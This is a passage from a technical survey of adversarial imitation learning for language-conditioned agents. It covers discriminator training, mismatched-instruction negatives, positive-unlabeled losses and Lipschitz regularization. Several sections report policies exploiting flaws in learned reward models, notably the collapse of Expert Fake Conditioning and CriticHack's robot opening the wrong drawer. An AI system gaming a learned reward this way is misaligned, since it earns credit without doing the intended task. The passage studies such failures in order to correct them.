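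Filtering does not solve PutNextLocal, although Żołna and colleagues write that it solves all levels with 8 times fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning. Their own figure for this level is 93.1%, well short of the 99% they require. Even with all 250,000 demonstrations, filtering reaches only 97.4%, while behavioural cloning reaches 99.9%. Something other than false negatives must be holding the agent back. The level's difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, since Fake Conditioning, their method of pairing the agent's episodes with wrong instructions, did better on this level without using the programmed reward.

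The problem can occur even with a single instruction. Żołna and colleagues repeated the test on GoToRedBall, a BabyAI level in which the instruction is always to go to the red ball. With the smallest set, unfiltered training reached 78.5% and filtered training reached 99.7%. With the largest, they reached 99.4% and 99.8%.

### AGILE's cutoff

Without a programmed reward, the discriminator is the only available measure of success, so Bahdanau and colleagues use its scores to filter its own training data. Before each update, they rank states from the buffer by score, discard the highest-scored ones as probable successes, and train on the rest. The share they keep is the *anticipated negative rate*, ρ. At ρ = 100% there is no filtering, and their preliminary experiments clearly showed that this prevented the discriminator from learning the reward properly.

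A batch of 256 needs 128 negatives. With ρ = 25%, this means drawing 512 states from the buffer, discarding the 384 with the highest scores and keeping the other 128. In general, the number to draw is the batch size divided by 2ρ. The published pseudocode divides by 2(1 − ρ) instead, which gives about 171 states, of which only 43 would remain after the cutoff. According to the next line of the pseudocode, half a batch remains, so the formula is probably a misprint, and reimplementations of AGILE should divide by 2ρ.

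If ρ is too large, successes remain among the negatives. If it is too small, the cutoff also removes near misses, such as a red circle two cells above the blue square instead of one. Near misses are the most useful negatives because the discriminator learns from them exactly where success ends. The next table gives both errors for a discriminator that ranks every success above every failure.

| Share of goal states in the buffer | ρ = 50%: negatives that are really successes | ρ = 50%: failures discarded | ρ = 25%: negatives that are really successes | ρ = 25%: failures discarded |
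|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 72% |
| 40% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 58% |
| 70% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The smaller ρ wastes most of the informative failures early in training, while the larger ρ lets false negatives back in later. The results on GridLU-Relations fit this pattern. With larger values of ρ, the agent learned faster at the start, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. With ρ = 25%, it remained stable and reached 99.5% success, averaged over five runs. A second agent, whose network read the instruction as a sequence of words without being given its grammar, reached 97.5% with the same setting. The discriminator's accuracy also rose faster at first and declined later when ρ was larger.

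Bahdanau and colleagues also compared the discriminator's rewards with the programmed reward during training. The rate at which it withheld earned rewards was always below 3%. Undeserved rewards were much more common, at 20% to 50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on ρ. Discarding too many near misses should produce this error, because the discriminator is then not trained to score them low. But undeserved rewards also increased later in training when ρ wasn't small enough. This differs from the idealized calculation, in which mislabelled successes only lose their reward. One possible reason, which Bahdanau and colleagues didn't test, is that when the discriminator can no longer use success to distinguish the agent's examples from the expert's, it relies on other features that some failures share with the expert's examples.

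Ranking the whole batch together helps when a single discriminator serves many instructions, because the cutoff can discard more states from the easy instructions than from the hard ones. Suppose half of the states in the batch belong to an instruction whose buffered states are 90% successes, and half to one whose buffered states are 10% successes. With accurate scores, ρ = 50% removes all the successes and no failures. Applying the same cutoff to each instruction separately would leave the first with negatives that are 80% successes and discard 44% of the second's failures. But the joint ranking works only if scores are comparable across instructions. If the discriminator scores one instruction's states too high in general, the cutoff will mostly discard that instruction's failures.

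A more basic weakness is that the ranking relies on the discriminator it is meant to protect. The cutoff can't distinguish real successes from failures that the discriminator misclassifies as successes, since both have high scores. It therefore tends to remove the examples that would correct the discriminator's worst mistakes, which the agent may find as it searches for high scores. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots by reinforcement learning, includes a method called VICE that guards against this by labelling every state the policy visits as a negative. If the agent finds a state that wrongly earns a high score, VICE trains the discriminator to lower it. This labelling produces false negatives, and AGILE gives up some protection against exploitation to avoid them.

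On GridLU-Relations, the weakness evidently did little harm, as the discriminator's accuracy with ρ = 25% peaked at 99.5%. Its early rankings must have been good enough to remove most successes before they became common, but they might not be on a harder task. Choosing ρ would also be difficult without a programmed reward to check against, and Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning it separately for each task.

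### Ending episodes early

*Actor early stopping* keeps successes out of the buffer instead of filtering them out later. Żołna and colleagues (2019) restart an episode once the discriminator's score has been above the episode's median for 10 steps in a row. This leaves the agent little time to produce successful states, so they remain much more common in the expert's data than in the agent's.

They tested the score-based rule on simulated robot arms learning from 100 human demonstrations per task, without language. On three tasks (lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another), they compared the rule with stopping after 50 steps and with stopping according to the programmed reward. Stopping according to the programmed reward worked best, which confirms that successful states in the agent's data were harmful. The score-based rule still reached human performance on all three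 tasks. A fixed limit could also work very well, but it was sensitive to the number of steps, and no single number suited every task.

Early stopping wasn't enough on harder tasks. In a separate lifting experiment, the agent earned one point for each step in which the task was solved, and scored about 165 out of a possible 200. Adding two irrelevant blocks to the scene reduced this to about 30. On a block-insertion task, the agent failed completely. Like AGILE's cutoff, early stopping depends on the discriminator's scores, so it works worst where those scores are unreliable. It also suits only a discriminator that judges single states. If the discriminator judges whole episodes, ending a successful episode sooner still leaves one successful episode among the negatives.

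### Matching answers, ties and human labels

The same labelling problem also arises in language models that learn to reason from expert solutions. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* labels a model's solution as positive if its final answer matches the expert's and negative otherwise. In a test of a 3-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems, this raised accuracy from 31% to 56% and the correlation between the learned reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47.

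That is a large effect, and the method goes further than Oracle Filtering because it moves successes to the positives instead of just removing them from the negatives. The model's own writing then appears in both groups, so the discriminator can no longer rely on style to identify the expert. But comparing answers is itself a simple programmed check, and it works because an arithmetic problem has one correct answer. An instruction to build an L has many correct results, most of which would not match any particular expert example.

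Cai and colleagues instead let their critic, which compares an expert answer with the model's, declare a tie. In their mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert answer and 0.55 for a tie, so naming a winner was its better option only when it was more than 55% likely to be right. The model received 0.6 for a tie, so an answer as good as the expert's got a steady reward instead of a random 0 or 1. During training, the share of pairs that the critic called ties settled at about 70%.

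Removing the tie option lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%. With a margin of almost 2 points on each figure, this is only moderate evidence that ties help. The critic can also use ties to avoid judging, since the 0.55 reward for a tie is more than it can get by guessing. When Cai and colleagues stopped the critic from reasoning before its verdict, it called every pair a tie and the model stopped learning.

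Another solution is to keep the agent's attempts out of the discriminator's training. In *PAKT* (2026), a robot-learning method, a person steers the robot before reinforcement learning begins and holds down a button while the task is in a successful state. This gives about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task, including deliberate near misses such as a memory module only partly inserted into its slot. The classifier stays frozen while the policy learns, so none of the agent's successes can be mislabelled as failures in the training data. The classifier also learns from near misses, which AGILE's cutoff tends to discard. However, a person has to label data for every task, and if the agent later finds a failure that the classifier scores as a success, the classifier is not retrained to correct the error.

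## Negatives made by changing the instruction

When an agent is told to go to the yellow key and does so, the episode is a success for that instruction but a failure for "go to the red ball". Changing the instruction therefore turns an agent's success into a correctly labelled negative. These *mismatched-instruction negatives* take almost no effort to make and require no programmed reward.

These negatives also make it harder for the discriminator to ignore the instruction, because a competent walk to the yellow key can be recognized as wrong only by comparing it with the instruction. *Masked IRL* (2025), which learns robot rewards from demonstrations and language, reports that a reward model merely given the instruction as an input easily overfits to spurious correlations.

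### Fake Conditioning

Żołna and colleagues introduced the technique on BabyAI under the name *Fake Conditioning*. They gather the distinct instructions from the demonstrations into a set and, for each episode, draw a replacement at random from the rest of the set. Only the discriminator receives the replacement, while the policy always acts on the original instruction. In *Agent Fake Conditioning*, the negatives are the agent's own episodes. With τ for an episode and c̃ for the replacement instruction, the loss is

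L = E_agent[−log(1 − D(c̃, τ))] + E_expert[−log D(c, τ)]

which differs from the ordinary loss only in having c̃ instead of c in the first term.

Replacing the instruction at random leaves few false negatives. Spilsbury and Ilin (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, count 36 possible instructions on GoToLocal, from two articles, six colours and three kinds of object. Each instruction matches one other except for "a" or "the", so a random replacement asks for the same colour and kind of object 1 time in 35. Even if the agent always succeeds, only about 3% of its negatives are false, compared with 100% in unfiltered training. The percentage is probably higher on PickupLoc, where "the yellow box" and "the box in front of you" can be the same box.

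The ideal discriminator changes too. If all instructions are equally common, its score for an episode τ under instruction c is

D* = e / (e + ā)

where e is how often experts produce τ when following c, and ā is how often the agent produces it when following the other instructions, on average. Consider again an agent that builds the same L for all 36 GridLU arrangements. Under the instruction to build an L, e and ā are both 1, so the score is 1/2 and GAIL's reward is 0.69. Under the other 35 instructions e is 0, and so is the reward. Once the agent builds an L only on request, ā falls to 0 and the score rises to 1. In ordinary adversarial training the reward for a success shrinks as the agent improves, but here it grows.

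When e and ā are both zero, the training data doesn't determine the score. This would happen if the agent dropped the ball one cell short whenever it had to put the green ball next to the red key, but never did so under other instructions, and experts never did it at all. Żołna and colleagues warn that the agent could exploit such errors, because the discriminator no longer trains on the agent's episodes with their original instructions.

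*Expert Fake Conditioning* also replaces the instructions, but it takes its negatives from the demonstrations. The same expert episodes appear as both positives and negatives, so the discriminator has to use the instruction to separate them. With Agent Fake Conditioning, this is only necessary once the agent behaves much like the expert, because until then the discriminator can tell them apart by behaviour alone. But Expert Fake Conditioning never trains the discriminator on the agent's behaviour, so its scores for unfamiliar behaviour are unreliable. It also isn't adversarial, so the discriminator could finish training before the policy starts.

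Both versions allow a shortcut. If the replacement instruction names a red ball and the room contains none, the discriminator can detect the mismatch from the missing object alone, whatever the agent did. When a discriminator that relies on this shortcut later rewards the policy, the named object is always present, so it classifies every episode as correct.

### The Done Detector and Blank Conditioning

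To cover these gaps, Żołna and colleagues designed two auxiliary discriminators. The *Done Detector* is trained to distinguish complete demonstrations from ones cut short, both with their original instructions. The named object is present in both groups, so its presence can't serve as a shortcut. *Blank Conditioning* replaces every instruction with the same blank one and trains the discriminator to distinguish agent from expert. This encourages the agent to stay close to the behaviour in the main discriminator's training data, but it again labels the agent's successes as negatives.

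| Discriminator | Positives | Negatives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Fake Conditioning | expert episodes, original instruction | agent episodes, another instruction | mistakes the agent makes under one instruction only |
| Expert Fake Conditioning | expert episodes, original instruction | expert episodes, another instruction | anything experts never do |
| Done Detector | expert episodes, original instruction | unfinished expert episodes, original instruction | a finished episode that achieves the wrong thing |
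| Blank Conditioning | expert episodes, blank instruction | agent episodes, blank instruction | whether the behaviour fits the instruction |

The Done Detector could also learn a shortcut. Every complete demonstration ends with the "done" action, so unless the shortened ones end with it too, the last action is enough to tell the two apart. A detector that learned only this would give the same reward to every episode that the agent ends, which wouldn't help the policy. The detector's large effect in the experiments suggests that it learned more than this.

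Żołna and colleagues implement all of these as separate outputs of one network, each with its own loss, and average the resulting rewards with equal weights.

### What the ablation shows

They compared the combinations on the same three levels and demonstration sets they used to test Oracle Filtering, the diagnostic that uses the programmed reward to remove successes from the negatives. The table gives the average success rate (%) over three runs for the smallest and full demonstration sets.

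| Method | GoToLocal, smallest | GoToLocal, full | PickupLoc, smallest | PickupLoc, full | PutNextLocal, smallest | PutNextLocal, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 52.3 | 98.7 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 26.9 | 94.9 |
| Agent Fake Conditioning | 90.3 | 99.5 | 89.5 | 99.5 | 91.4 | 99.1 |
| with Done Detector | 98.9 | 99.8 | 96.5 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| with Blank Conditioning | 64.2 | 99.7 | 85.3 | 99.4 | 59.4 | 99.5 |
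| with both | 94.6 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 81.5 | 99.5 |
| Expert Fake Conditioning | 89.0 | 99.4 | 72.5 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 53.1 |
| with Done Detector | 99.4 | 99.7 | 93.1 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 99.6 |
| with Blank Conditioning | 94.5 | 99.8 | 88.9 | 94.1 | 37.6 | 78.5 |
| with both | 99.3 | 99.7 | 93.2 | 97.3 | 95.6 | 98.1 |

The largest gain is on PutNextLocal with the smallest set, where Agent Fake Conditioning raises success from 26.9% to 91.4% and adding the Done Detector raises it to 98.2%. Oracle Filtering reaches only 66.7% there, probably because filtering corrects the labels but still lets the discriminator ignore which object should go next to which, while changing the instruction addresses both problems. On the other two levels, Oracle Filtering beats Agent Fake Conditioning alone by about 9 points with the smallest sets, but adding the Done Detector closes most of that gap.

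Blank Conditioning was less reliable. It helped the expert-only variant on GoToLocal and PickupLoc with the smallest sets, but on PutNextLocal it lowered success from 91.0% to 37.6%. Żołna and colleagues had expected its false negatives to do little harm because the main reward stayed clean, but they now consider them the main reason for its poor results.

Without auxiliaries, Expert Fake Conditioning reaches 91.0% on PutNextLocal with the smallest set and 97.9% with the middle one, but only 53.1% with the full one. A single unlucky run can't explain the drop, because a three-run average of 53.1% means that at least two runs ended below 80%. Żołna and colleagues think the agent exploited a discriminator that had never been trained on the agent's behaviour. Adding the Done Detector raises the figure to 99.6%, but on PickupLoc with the full set the same combination does worse than the unfiltered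 baseline. Training on both kinds of mismatched negatives was no better than using the agent's alone.

The technique can even help on a task that has a single instruction, if other instructions are available for training. An agent trained on GoToLocal's many instructions with the smallest set reached 98.9% on GoToRedBall. The unfiltered baseline, trained only on red-ball demonstrations, reached 78.5%, although it had many more examples of that task.

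### Motion skills and navigation

Liao, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same neglect of the condition in legged robots. In *Integrating Controllable Motion Skills from Demonstrations*, they trained single policies to perform several skills, such as trotting, waving and walking like a zombie. Their discriminator received a skill label along with two successive states of the robot, but it tended to ignore the label, especially as they added skills. They therefore gave it real motion clips with wrong labels as additional negatives. Unlike Agent Fake Conditioning, their method also keeps the agent's motions with their correct labels as negatives, which suits their aim of reproducing a style of movement, not just completing a task.

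The evaluation matched each of 2,000 simulated motions, generated with randomly chosen labels, to the most similar reference clip. With the mismatched negatives, the motions covered the skills more fully and evenly. A measure of variety rose by 40% for the four-legged robot and by 7%, 22% and 0.2% in three humanoid tasks. However, variety and coverage don't measure whether the robot performed the skill specified by its label. A comparison method with a different discriminator loss and no mismatched negatives also covered the skills widely. The conditions were labels rather than sentences, and a separate language model chose a label for each command.

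Zhou and Small (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, change instructions to create extra positives rather than negatives. Their agent navigates through photographed buildings by following human-written directions that average 29 words. They train a second network to write directions for a given path. This network writes alternative directions for expert paths, describes the agent's own paths so that these can serve as positives, and supplies new directions for the policy to practise on.

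Describing the agent's paths lowered success from 44.9% to 42.7% when used alone. The generated directions appeared only among the positives, so the discriminator learned to recognize them and gave high rewards regardless of the agent's actions. Adding alternative directions for expert paths raised success to 50.4%. The agent practised on those directions too, so generated text also appeared among the negatives. All three uses together gave 53.0%. Fake Conditioning largely avoids the problem of recognizable generated text by taking its replacements from the experts' own instructions. Still, it draws uniformly from the distinct instructions, so an instruction that is rare in the demonstrations will be more common among the negatives than the positives.

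In the same experiment, AGILE reached 23.1%, well below behavioural cloning's 44.5%. Zhou and Small suspect that AGILE's sparse, all-or-nothing reward is the cause. Its discriminator also receives only one state at a time, so it can't evaluate a whole route.

### When the changed instruction may still fit

Human instructions overlap far more than BabyAI's templates. "Tidy the desk" and "put the cup away" can describe the same movement, so a mismatched pair may be a success. *Positive-unlabeled learning* allows for this by treating doubtful examples as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Xu and Denil treat all of the agent's data this way, in tasks without language.

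Let η be the share of successes in the unlabelled data. If these successes are distributed like the expert's, the average of any quantity f over the unlabelled data is

E_unlabelled[f] = η E_expert[f] + (1 − η) E_failures[f]

Setting f to −log(1 − D) and rearranging gives the average loss on failures without a single labelled failure. The complete loss is

L = η E_expert[−log D] + { E_unlabelled[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)] }

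The part in braces estimates a quantity that can't be negative, but the estimate can be. If the network memorizes the expert's examples and scores them close to 1, the last term falls without limit. The *non-negative* version prevents this by keeping the part in braces from falling below a small allowance, −β. Xu and Denil print this loss twice, the second time with the expert and agent terms inside the braces swapped, so reimplementations should follow the form above.

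Let u be the density of the unlabelled data. The ideal score at a state is then ηe/u, capped at 1. When η is correct and the assumption about successes holds, every success that doesn't resemble a failure scores 1. η has to rise as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil keep it fixed. If η = 0.5 and 70% of the agent's states are successes, a success scores 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, compared with 0.59 in ordinary training. If the agent always succeeds, a success scores 0.5 under both methods.

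The correction can lower the scores of the agent's successes when they cover a narrower range than the expert's. In the earlier example, where the agent learned only one of four goal arrangements, positive-unlabeled learning with η = 0.5 lowers that arrangement's score from 0.26 to 0.18. The method therefore depends on the network generalizing from the expert's other arrangements. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the loss only encourages some share of the unlabelled data to count as successes, and that the network's biases determine which ones.

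On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, the method clearly beat a version of GAIL that used heavy image distortion to reduce overfitting. It came close to the expert at lifting an object and did much better than GAIL at stacking, but didn't master stacking. GAIL's discriminator gradually stopped recognizing expert demonstrations outside its training set, while the positive-unlabeled discriminator kept recognizing all of them. On lifting, the discriminator rejected everything when η was low and accepted everything when η was high, and 0.5 worked best. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also uses 0.5 throughout. However, Xu and Denil warn that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations, and they leave a method for choosing it to future work.

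### CounterAlign

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota et al., 2026) combines changed instructions, adversarial training and positive-unlabeled learning to improve *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. All training is offline, using only recorded expert demonstrations.

CounterAlign has two discriminators, and both take an instruction, an observation and a short sequence of actions. The adversarial discriminator distinguishes the expert's actions from those the policy proposes for the same recorded observation. The relabeling discriminator predicts whether the actions suit the instruction. Its negatives are expert examples with either the instruction or the actions replaced.

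Kondoh and colleagues choose replacement instructions by similarity rather than uniformly at random. They compare the example with demonstrations of the candidate instruction, multiply the similarity of the observations by that of the actions, and take the highest product as the candidate's score. The mismatch is trivial to detect if the score is too low, but if it is too high, the new instruction may be correct, so they don't use the pair as a negative. The score doesn't depend on the wording of either instruction.

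They also replace the instruction and the actions together, using another demonstration with a similar view and robot pose. The new actions carry out the new instruction in their original scene and may do so in this one, so these examples go into the non-negative positive-unlabeled loss as unlabelled data. The discriminator's full loss is

L = λ L_labelled + (1 − λ) L_unlabelled − α H(D)

where L_labelled is the ordinary classification loss, L_unlabelled is the positive-unlabeled one, and λ sets the balance between them. H(D) is the average entropy of the scores on labelled examples, which is highest when they are all 1/2. Subtracting it discourages extreme certainty, much as C-GAIL's penalty does. Kondoh and colleagues report that without this term the scores saturate and the reward becomes useless.

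The reward is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two scores. The policy still learns only from the expert's actions, giving more weight to those with a higher estimated value. This restriction limits how far the policy can stray into behaviour that the discriminators misjudge, but it also means the experiments don't test how reliable the reward would be for an agent that explores freely.

They evaluated the method on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks. The benchmark changes the objects' appearance or position, the wording of the instruction, or the task itself. The position and task changes are the most informative because repeating memorized movements isn't enough to succeed. The table shows the success rate as they added each component, for two of the eight position and task tests and averaged over all eight.

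| Version | LIBERO-Goal, changed task | LIBERO-Object, changed position | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Offline training without relabeling | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| + relabeled negatives | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| + entropy term | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| + unlabelled examples | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| + relabeled data for the value estimate (full method) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

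More than half of the average gain over cloning comes before any relabeling. Relabeled negatives alone add less than 1 point, and the later components bring the total gain from relabeling to about 6.5 points. Each test had 100 trials, so chance could account for any single step in the average, though probably not for the full 6.5 points. Results might vary even more between training runs. Adding unlabelled examples raised the score on one test by 6 points and lowered it on another by 16. The full method also did worse than cloning on all four tests with changed object appearance, by 8 or 9 points on two and by 1 or 2 on the others.

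On a real robot, the full method scored higher than cloning on all four tasks, with 10 trials per task. On placing dishes in a rack, for example, it scored 0.85 against cloning's 0.60. On CALVIN, a benchmark with more varied demonstrations, it completed an average of 4.03 tasks in a row out of five, compared with 3.93 for cloning. The extra networks increase the trained parameters from 3.4 billion to 12.7 billion, so training needs at least five high-end GPUs instead of one.

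### The wrong drawer

Changed instructions are now also common in reward models that are fully trained before policy training starts. *RynnValue* (2026) replaces the instruction in 10% of its training samples and trains the model to predict a mismatch. Lee and Wagenmaker pair successful robot videos with instructions that the robot failed to carry out or nearly carried out. They also cut videos short to create partial successes, much as the Done Detector does.

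These negatives may still leave out the errors that matter most to a policy. According to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), changed instructions teach a model to tell tasks apart, but a robot that puts an object in the wrong place gets only one relation in the scene wrong. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found an error of this kind when they used Lee and Wagenmaker's model as the reward for a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer. Success rose by 5.9 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 11.6 points. With a programmed reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

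A second reward model, Robometer, had the same effect. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most other failures made little progress and were easy to reject. The researchers corrected the reward by redrawing each episode with the objects not named in the instruction back in their starting positions, then scoring it again. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no extra reward, and training on the corrected reward raised success by 14.1 points without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures.

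## Gradient penalties, spectral normalization and weight limits

Better negatives correct what the discriminator learns, but they don't limit how abruptly its score changes between similar examples. A discriminator whose score jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the expert's data classifies perfectly, but it gives the policy no reward for getting closer to the expert's behavior. Gradient penalties, spectral normalization and weight limits make the score change more gradually. They are forms of *regularization*, which constrains a network in addition to training it to fit its data. Extensive evidence supports them, but nearly all of it comes from agents that learn a single task without language.

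### Why a gradual score gives a usable reward

The last layer of a discriminator outputs a number h, called the *logit*, which can take any value. The score is D = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), so a logit of 0 gives a score of 1/2, and GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + e^h). The logit has *Lipschitz constant* K if, for any two inputs x and x′,

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

A small Lipschitz constant K counteracts saturation. Suppose the agent's behaviour lies 2 units from the expert's. With K = 1, the discriminator's logits for the two behaviours can differ by at most 2. If they are −1 and 1, the agent earns a reward of 0.31 and the expert's behaviour would earn 1.31. If the logit rises evenly between them, an attempt that gets halfway earns 0.69, so the policy can learn from partial progress. With K = 100, the logit can stay at −20 until the agent is 0.4 units from the expert, then climb to 20.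 In that case, an agent that has covered 80% of the distance still earns almost nothing.

Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant K also makes near misses harder to reject. If a success and a near miss are only 0.1 units apart, K = 1 lets their logits differ by at most 0.1. Logits of 0.05 and −0.05, for example, give rewards of 0.72 and 0.67. The units matter too, because rescaling pixels from the range 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies every distance by 255.

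Blondé and colleagues give another reason to want a reward that changes gradually. A narrow peak in the reward can produce a peak in the value estimate, which the policy then learns to exploit. Summing rewards over a whole episode tends to dilute such peaks, but an algorithm that fits each value estimate to its own later estimates passes them on to earlier estimates.

A short calculation shows how steep the value can become. Let δ be the reward's Lipschitz constant, let each step count γ times as much as the one before, and suppose that a small change in the current state and action grows by a factor of at most c per step. The value's Lipschitz constant is then at most

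δ(1 + γc + γ²c² + …) = δ/(1 − γc)

as long as γc is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the value can be 100 times as steep as the reward. If small changes grow by 2% per step, the sum has no upper limit.

Blondé and colleagues publish a smaller bound, δ/√(1 − γ²C), in which C corresponds to c². Their proof assumes that the square of a sum is at most the sum of the squares, which isn't true in general. For an agent whose state never changes and whose reward is δ times that state, the value's true slope is 100δ, but their formula allows only about 7δ. A smaller δ still lowers the corrected limit on the value's slope, so their main conclusion holds.

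None of this applies directly to AGILE, because its reward is all-or-nothing and jumps even when the discriminator's score changes gradually. If smoothness helps AGILE, it is probably by helping the discriminator generalize to states it hasn't trained on.

### Gradient penalties

A *gradient penalty* adds a term to the discriminator's loss that measures how steeply the output changes at chosen inputs x̂:

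L_penalized = L + λ E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − g)²]

Here ∇D(x̂) is the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input, λ is the weight of the penalty and g is the target for the gradient's length. Setting g = 0 penalizes any nonzero slope, while setting g = 1 penalizes any slope other than 1. The penalty with g = 1 therefore also discourages a completely flat discriminator. Blondé and colleagues found that a one-sided version, which penalizes only slopes above 1, performed about as well.

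The penalty acts only where training evaluates it. One option is to use the expert's own examples, with or without added noise. The most common choice is to take random mixtures of an expert example and an agent example:

x̂ = u·x_expert + (1 − u)·x_agent, with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

Blondé and colleagues compared these mixtures with noisy copies of expert examples and noisy copies of agent examples, all with g = 1 and λ = 10. All three penalties closed most of the gap left by training without a penalty. Mixtures gave the highest returns on every task except the easiest, and the noisy versions became unstable late in training on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

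They explain this by where the penalty is applied. Mixtures lie on the lines between agent and expert examples, so they create a gradual slope in the direction the agent should move, and they move closer to the expert examples as the agent improves. The noise stays equally large throughout training. Its variance was 10, which is very large for observations clipped to between −5 and 5, so the comparison provides little evidence about mild noise around expert examples.

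The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to the score or the logit. Blondé and colleagues apply it to the score D, whereas *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the logit. The slope of D is D(1 − D) times the slope of the logit. At D = 0.001, a logit slope of 100 gives a score slope of only about 0.1, so a penalty on the score with g = 0 is small. A saturated discriminator can therefore satisfy this penalty at states where it gives the agent no guidance.

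Whether the limit applies to the score or the logit also affects the reward. If the slope of the score D is at most K, the slope of −log(1 − D) is at most K/(1 − D), which is close to K early in training, when the agent's scores are near 0. The slope of the alternative reward, log D, is at most K/D, or 1,000K at a score of 0.001. Blondé and colleagues suggest that this is why log D worked badly in their experiments. But if the limit applies to the logit, neither reward can be steeper than the logit, so their explanation holds only for penalties on the score.

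### Spectral normalization and AGILE's weight limit

*Spectral normalization* limits how much each layer of the network can stretch its input, instead of measuring slopes at sampled points. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The largest singular value of W, written σ, is the greatest factor by which W can stretch any input. Dividing W by σ makes that factor 1. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, don't stretch their input, so a plain stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 everywhere.

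Computing σ exactly at every update would be slow, so implementations estimate it by *power iteration*. They keep a vector u for each matrix and repeat three steps:

v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖
σ ≈ ‖Wv‖
u_new = Wv / ‖Wv‖

For a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the largest singular value σ is 3. Starting from u = (1, 0), the first round of power iteration gives 2.86 and the second gives 2.998. One round per update is usually enough to keep the estimate current because the weights change little between updates. Orsini and colleagues describe the divisor as the largest eigenvalue, but reimplementations need the largest singular value. For example, the only eigenvalue of a matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) is zero, yet the matrix stretches the input (0, 1) tenfold.

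AGILE uses a simpler limit. After each update, it multiplies the incoming weights w of each discriminator unit by min(1, 1/‖w‖), so that their norm never exceeds 1. Bahdanau and colleagues call this step crucial, but their account of the training includes no figures for a run without it, so we don't know how large its effect was or what kind of failure it prevented.

Limiting each unit separately is weaker than limiting the whole layer. Suppose a layer has 64 units with identical incoming weights of length 1. An input of length 1 in the same direction as those weights produces an output of 1 from every unit, so the output vector has length √64 = 8. The layer has made its input 8 times longer while staying within AGILE's per-unit limit. Three such layers in a row can make it 512 times longer. Spectral normalization would divide all the weights in each layer by 8.

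This is the worst case for 64 ordinary units. If their incoming weights are all perpendicular to one another, the layer doesn't stretch its input, and the two limits agree. However, AGILE's discriminator processes images with convolutions, which apply each unit to a patch of 3 by 3 cells at every position. Because the patches overlap, the stretch can be up to 3 times larger, which raises the worst case to 24 per layer.

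### Convergence in theory

In the xy game, the discriminator's slope is y, so a gradient penalty with g = 0 and λ = 1/2 subtracts y²/2 from the discriminator's objective. This produces the same damping that stopped the circling in that game. With steps of size 0.1, the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues in Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin's test falls from √1.01 to √0.91, which is below 1, so the steps converge.

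With g = 1, the same penalty pushes the slope towards 1 or −1, but the game can settle only at a slope of 0. The discriminator's slope is still nonzero when the agent reaches the expert, so it pushes the agent past. With small steps, x ends up swinging between about −1.4 and 1.4 indefinitely, whereas a target of 0 stops the cycling in this game.

Experiments favour g = 1. Blondé and colleagues tried g = 0 because such penalties have convergence guarantees, but their agents performed poorly unless λ was very small. Orsini and colleagues found g = 1 slightly better in most environments, although g = 0 was much better for hammering a nail with human demonstrations. The theory describes behaviour near the equilibrium, but an untrained agent is far from it and needs a reward slope to follow. A heavy penalty with g = 0 may flatten the reward before the agent gets near the expert. Reducing λ or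 switching from g = 1 to g = 0 late in training might combine the advantages, but neither group reports testing such a schedule.

A proof from September 2026 concerns a different benefit, the amount of data that training needs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, study an algorithm with two regularizers. One keeps the policy close to a reference policy. The other penalizes the size of the learned reward r through

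(α/2) [ω E_expert[r²] + (1 − ω) E_agent[r²]]

summed over the steps of an episode, where α sets the strength and ω the balance between expert and agent data. After K episodes of practice with N expert demonstrations, the error is at most of order 1/K + 1/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Comparable earlier guarantees for adversarial imitation required data in proportion to 1/ε² to reach an error of ε. Halving the error used to take four times as much data, and now takes twice as much.

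The result doesn't explain why gradient penalties work. Zhou and colleagues point out that the quadratic term limits the size of the reward but needn't make it smooth. The term is closer to C-GAIL's penalty, which also pulls the discriminator's output towards a neutral value. The error is measured on the regularized objective with α fixed, so it isn't the same as the agent's shortfall on the task. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those produced during training, so the latest policy could still oscillate. Their algorithm also adds an exploration bonus that ordinary GAIL-style training doesn't have.

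### Two studies that disagree

Blondé et al. and Orsini et al. ran the main experiments on these methods. Both groups used simulated bodies, a programmed reward for evaluation and no language, but they reached different conclusions about whether the discriminator's steepness needs to be limited.

| | Blondé and colleagues | Orsini and colleagues |
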